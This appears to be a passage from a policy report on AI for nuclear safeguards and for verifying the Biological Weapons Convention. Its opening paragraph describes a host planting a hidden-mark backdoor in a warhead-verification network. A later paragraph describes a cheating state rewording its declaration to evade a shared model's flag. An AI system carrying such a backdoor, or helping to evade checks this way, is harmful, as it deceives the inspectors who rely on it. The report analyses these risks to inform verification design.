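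Inspectors would also have reason to distrust the network, because the host could have trained it to accept fakes that carry a hidden mark. If it rejected 60 of the inspectors' own decoys in a row, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it would accept no more than 5 per cent of similar decoys. But those decoys wouldn't carry the hidden mark, so the test would miss this kind of tampering. The risk of such tampering is the best argument for having the host and inspectors train the network together from the start.

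### Why video review and seismology came first

The warhead network uses physics as dependable as that of the seismic stations, but it exists only in simulation. Unlike the network, video review and NET-VISA use data that the IAEA and the CTBTO already had permission to collect, so analysing them with better software required no new access. Operators declare when they move casks, which helps inspectors label the images, and seismologists can check the location of many earthquakes against local records. Nobody outside a nuclear-armed state has a comparable set of real and fake warheads.

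Permanent staff also made a difference. Over the roughly seven years it took to develop NET-VISA, the same organisation could keep the old program running, test the new one and have analysts correct its mistakes. A new inspectorate created by a treaty would start without such a record.

Using AI in safeguards is less politically sensitive than using it in nuclear command. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, suggested that governments start with AI's benefits for the IAEA because this could lead to limited cooperation. This was sensible, though the 2026 review conference ended without consensus.

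### What worries inspectors

The IAEA asked 30 outside experts about AI at a workshop in January 2025. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), concludes that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Part of the reason is that people cannot always explain how a model reached its answer. A government accused of diverting plutonium will ask for evidence, and it cannot examine or rebut an unexplained score from a model.

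Video review largely avoids this problem. If the software flags a cask, the inspector can show the government the images, and it no longer matters how the software found them. Seismologists can show their recordings in the same way. Inspectors using a warhead classifier can't do this, because the host has deliberately hidden the evidence behind the classifier's answer. If the classifier labels a warhead fake, the two sides can repeat the measurement, but they can't look inside the warhead to settle the argument.

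In open-source analysis, an analyst can cite the documents that a program found, but the program's ranking also influences which countries and companies get a closer look. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has had to deny that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal. He said AI helps to filter and order sources, while inspectors draw the conclusions. An accused state has an interest in claiming otherwise, so the agency would benefit from keeping a record of what its software did in each case.

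A more technical worry is that inspectors have thousands of images of ordinary cask movements but few, if any, of someone stealing fuel. A thief would probably avoid a standard cask, so a model trained to find casks might miss the theft. The old motion detector was inefficient, but it would have flagged the movement. The workshop's report suggests exploring models that look for unexpected movements, and using artificial images to fill gaps in the training data. Artificial images help only with methods of theft that someone has thought of.

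A state might also tamper with the data. The IAEA can protect its own cameras with seals and digital signatures, but it can't protect online material this way. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, warn of fake information and manipulated satellite images. A state could publish dozens of plausible papers about harmless research to hide one that revealed its programme. According to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, the IAEA has started a project on the computer security of AI in nuclear facilities that lists data manipulation among the risks.

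Finally, the agency depends on models that others have built. It runs its language model offline, so the supplier can't read inspectors' questions or withdraw the service during a dispute. But an offline model falls behind the best commercial ones unless someone keeps replacing it, and each replacement has to be tested. Euratom's video tool depends on others' work less obviously, because its inspectors train a small classifier for each camera, but every classifier relies on a general vision model that they didn't train. If that model fails to recognize something, the classifiers for many cameras could miss it too. The workshop's report recommends considering smaller, more transparent models for searching and sorting text, where they sometimes perform better than large ones.

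## The proposal for AI verification of the bioweapons ban

In September 2025, President Trump promised to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The convention has no inspectors, no sensors and no agreed procedure for judging compliance, whereas the IAEA and the CTBTO added AI to monitoring that states had already accepted.

### Fifty years without inspectors

The convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its 189 members promise never to develop, produce or hold biological weapons. The negotiators left out inspections, partly because the Soviet Union wouldn't accept them and partly because the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, thought such weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent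 members can veto an investigation.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't admit the military's role until 1992. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the deaths at more than 100, but researchers have documented only about two thirds of that number. It adds that American officials have raised concerns about Russia's compliance for years without getting an answer.

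Members began exchanging voluntary yearly declarations in 1987. In the 1990s they negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Both objections have some basis in the biology. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and its operators can clean it before an inspector arrives, so the inspector might learn a company's secrets without learning much about whether it was complying.

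Talks on verification then stalled for two decades. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*, Sullivan (2021) urged members to abandon "old all-or-nothing mindsets" and try practical measures. A year later, members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification was one of its seven topics. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) pointed to open-source and forensic methods that may not have been available around 2000, but saw a gap between what is technically possible and what governments will accept.

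### What Washington did after the speech

In his 58-minute speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump spent less than two minutes on biological weapons. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He also blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID pandemic, a claim that is still disputed.

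*A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post on The Trench by a specialist with 29 years' experience of the convention's meetings, reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. The American delegation submitted no working paper on the idea to the working group that December. *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (CBW Events, 2025) counts four papers, all on other matters or from other members.

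Instead, the United States held a lunchtime event on 15 December. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as a topic. DiNanno, the under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag risky research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early, trace its source, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification in his last paragraph without connecting it to AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would ensure that such a system worked and kept people's confidence, the speakers avoided the question.

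DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that he hoped to have the system soon, but at that year's working group sessions American delegates mainly argued about the scope of future talks. In February they proposed that verification should cover only the articles that ban the weapons and require their destruction, while many other delegations wanted it to cover more, according to the daily reports in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August the Americans questioned the phrase "legally-binding". The only working paper submitted by the start of the August session was from Iran and dealt with attacks on medical and biological sites, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The reports on the two sessions describe no American proposal for an AI system, though in August the chair warned that AI was designing viruses not found in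 nature.

The administration offered grants for research on the dangers of chemical and biological AI models, and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that it is reviving biosecurity efforts after earlier cuts. These programmes may make an attack less likely, but they don't check whether a government is keeping the treaty.

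There seems to be no public pilot of a verification system, so there are no results to judge. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) found in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that AI verification of the convention was still at the stage of exploratory discussion, and that nobody had yet used AI even to help prepare declarations.

By the end of August, members had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the draft only proposed that a 2027 review conference set up another working group, on compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal in December "the whole process risks imploding". When the last session opened on 7 December 2026, UN secretary-general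 António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Was it a missed opportunity?

In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Fluegel (2025) argued that diplomats were paying too much attention to the technical merits of the speech. Fluegel thought it mattered more that a government with a long record of resisting verification had raised the subject itself, and that Russia had called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel suggested winning Trump over by letting the United States export its AI to poorer countries, which could use it for medical research and for their declarations. NTI also welcomed the announcement.

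The Trench was sceptical from the start because a real initiative would have come with concept notes or at least an official who could explain it. On the substance, events have supported this view, and they are also consistent with Fluegel's warning in early December 2025 that the opening was already closing for lack of follow-up. Russia's praise meant little, since Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting on the day of the American event. A year after the speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and bioweapons.

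### Checking declarations against other records

Comparing declarations with other records is the most practical of the proposed tasks. Governments' declarations cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks and relevant laws. They arrive in several languages, some as scanned forms and others as free text. A language model could turn them into one database, then compare each entry with the previous year's and with scientific papers, patents, tenders and trade records.

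Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* gives two examples of what such a program might flag: a sudden change in a country's purchases of equipment for working with dangerous pathogens, and a laboratory that abruptly stops publishing. An analyst would look for an innocent explanation, such as a new vaccine project or a lost grant, before anyone asked the government about it.

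The data are incomplete and spread across many owners. Publishers have the papers, while customs agencies and companies have most of the trade data. The convention's small support unit holds the declarations, but of the 113 that members submitted in the year covered by its 2025 report, 74 were restricted. A system that used only public declarations would therefore have 39, about one for every five members. Missing declarations are weak evidence of wrongdoing. Since 2020, 53 members have submitted none, and Smith and colleagues attribute gaps like these more to a lack of staff and money than to political resistance.

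Open countries would also attract more suspicion than closed ones. Suppose the program wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000. A country that publishes 1,000 relevant records a year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false flag, while a country that publishes 50 has a 5 per cent chance. The second country might publish less because it is hiding something, or just because it has few laboratories.

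A mistaken flag does little harm if it leads to a private question between embassies. If it becomes public, the flagged institute could lose foreign partners or have trouble buying equipment. The declarations are voluntary, so a government that feels unfairly treated can disclose less in its next one or stop sending them, leaving the system less to analyse.

Using AI to help governments write declarations is safer than using it to judge the declarations, and Smith and colleagues suggest that it could find inconsistencies before a government submits its report. Fluegel's plan to supply American software for this would work better if each country ran it on its own computers, since few would want their biodefence drafts to pass through an American company. Using the same model to write and check declarations is also risky, because it could miss the same errors twice.

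### Spotting an unnatural outbreak

A program looking for a leak or an attack would need data on who fell ill, when and where, along with laboratory results, genetic sequences and weather records. Hospitals and health ministries hold most of this, so the government under suspicion usually controls the best evidence.

After the leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, the Soviet secret police confiscated hospital records. In the early 1990s, American and Russian scientists interviewed the victims' families and found that on one particular day that April, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Software could have found that pattern in seconds, but it would have needed the addresses and dates of illness that the Soviet government was concealing.

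A false alarm would hurt public health as well as diplomacy. Countries that report an outbreak promptly already risk losing trade and tourists. If they also risked an accusation of making weapons, some would wait longer to report, and natural epidemics would spread further. The dispute over COVID's origin also makes the proposed system harder to trust, because the government offering to build it had already taken a side.

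### Tracing a sample

After an attack, investigators compare the agent's genetic make-up with known strains to narrow down where it came from. If someone has engineered the agent, their choices of genetic parts and methods may show a recognisable style. PRIF thinks machine learning could help identify the designer from that style, but warns that a designer could change these choices to avoid detection.

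A classifier trained on published designs can identify only the laboratories in its training data. If a secret laboratory made the agent, the classifier may attribute it to the open laboratory with the most similar design habits. It would need a way to indicate that no known laboratory matches, and a reference collection that includes military strains, which governments are unlikely to share.

The best-known investigation of this kind began after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. The FBI, which had unusually good access, collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain and traced the spores to a flask at a US Army laboratory. But a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. International investigators can look into alleged attacks at the UN secretary-general's request,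 but they can't order laboratories to hand over samples as the FBI did.

A mistake could do the most harm here because the accusation might lead to sanctions or retaliation. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in South-East Asia, partly on the evidence of yellow spots on leaves. Other scientists found that the spots were largely bee droppings, and the affair damaged American credibility for years. In *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (July 2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense urged the United States to invest in AI for tracing attacks, though other governments would have reason to doubt a result they couldn't reproduce.

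### What it would take for everyone to trust the system

Members would first need to see the same data. Intelligence agencies probably hold the most revealing evidence about secret programmes and would be reluctant to share it. If the United States fed classified reports into the system, nobody else could check the results, but without those reports the system would depend mainly on what governments and scientists choose to disclose.

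Members would also need to examine the model. If every member had a copy, each could use a cryptographic hash to check that the copies were identical, then run the model on the same records and confirm that it produced the same flag. But a member that was cheating could use its copy to reword its declaration until the flag disappeared. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a pilot that would publish summaries but no code or models. Withholding the model would make cheating harder, but governments would have to trust software they couldn't inspect, which is much the same problem that inspectors face with a rival's warning system.

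Establishing agreed error rates would be even harder. If five of the 189 members had secret programmes, and in a given year the system flagged 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest, it would flag four guilty states and about nine innocent ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 1 per cent would still leave about two innocent states flagged. But to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, testers would need to run the system on about 300 honest states without wrongly flagging any, and there aren't that many states. Testing individual laboratories would provide more cases, but nobody could be sure that all the supposedly innocent ones were innocent.

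Someone would have to run the system, choose its data and decide when a flag justifies questioning a state. Many governments would object if that were the United States or an American company. The convention's support unit would be more acceptable, but it would need many more staff and a mandate from the members, who decide by consensus. It would also need rules for responding to a flag, including a requirement to give the accused state reasons it can dispute.

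### A breach that depends on purpose

Even a body with all of this would have trouble specifying what the model should look for. The convention bans any germ or toxin held in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. This wording covers agents that nobody has invented yet, but it also means that whether a laboratory is legal depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory may be breaking the treaty even if its equipment and experiments are identical to those of a legal one.

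A program that learns from examples needs someone to label them as legal or illegal, and governments disagree about the labels. The United States says Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine and took the complaint to the Security Council, which rejected its request for an investigation. A model trained on American judgments would learn to flag Russian institutes, while Russian judgments would train it to flag laboratories in Ukraine. Each version might score very well on its own government's test. Better software wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because each government could cite a model that supported its position.

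If verification also covered the duty to cooperate on peaceful biology, as many members want, the labels would be even vaguer. *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each state decides for itself what compliance with that duty means.

Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026) argue in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* that AI can assist human judgement on compliance but can't replace it. Almost everyone who has written about the proposal agrees. IAEA inspectors already use AI this way, but the bioweapons ban has no inspectors for AI to assist. Anything the AI flagged would go to national governments, which would interpret it much as they interpret other information about their rivals.

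The one-year voluntary pilot proposed in Georgetown Security Studies Review would avoid most of these disputes by using only existing declarations and public data. Its measures of success would include whether declarations became more complete, how many questions members asked and resolved, and whether members found the process fair. Good results would justify using AI to improve reporting but wouldn't show that AI could find a weapons programme.

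Researchers could come closer with a historical test, giving a model only the records that were public before 1992 and checking whether it could distinguish the Soviet weapons institutes from ordinary ones. They would have to train a model specially for this, because the training data of today's language models already includes accounts of the Soviet programme.
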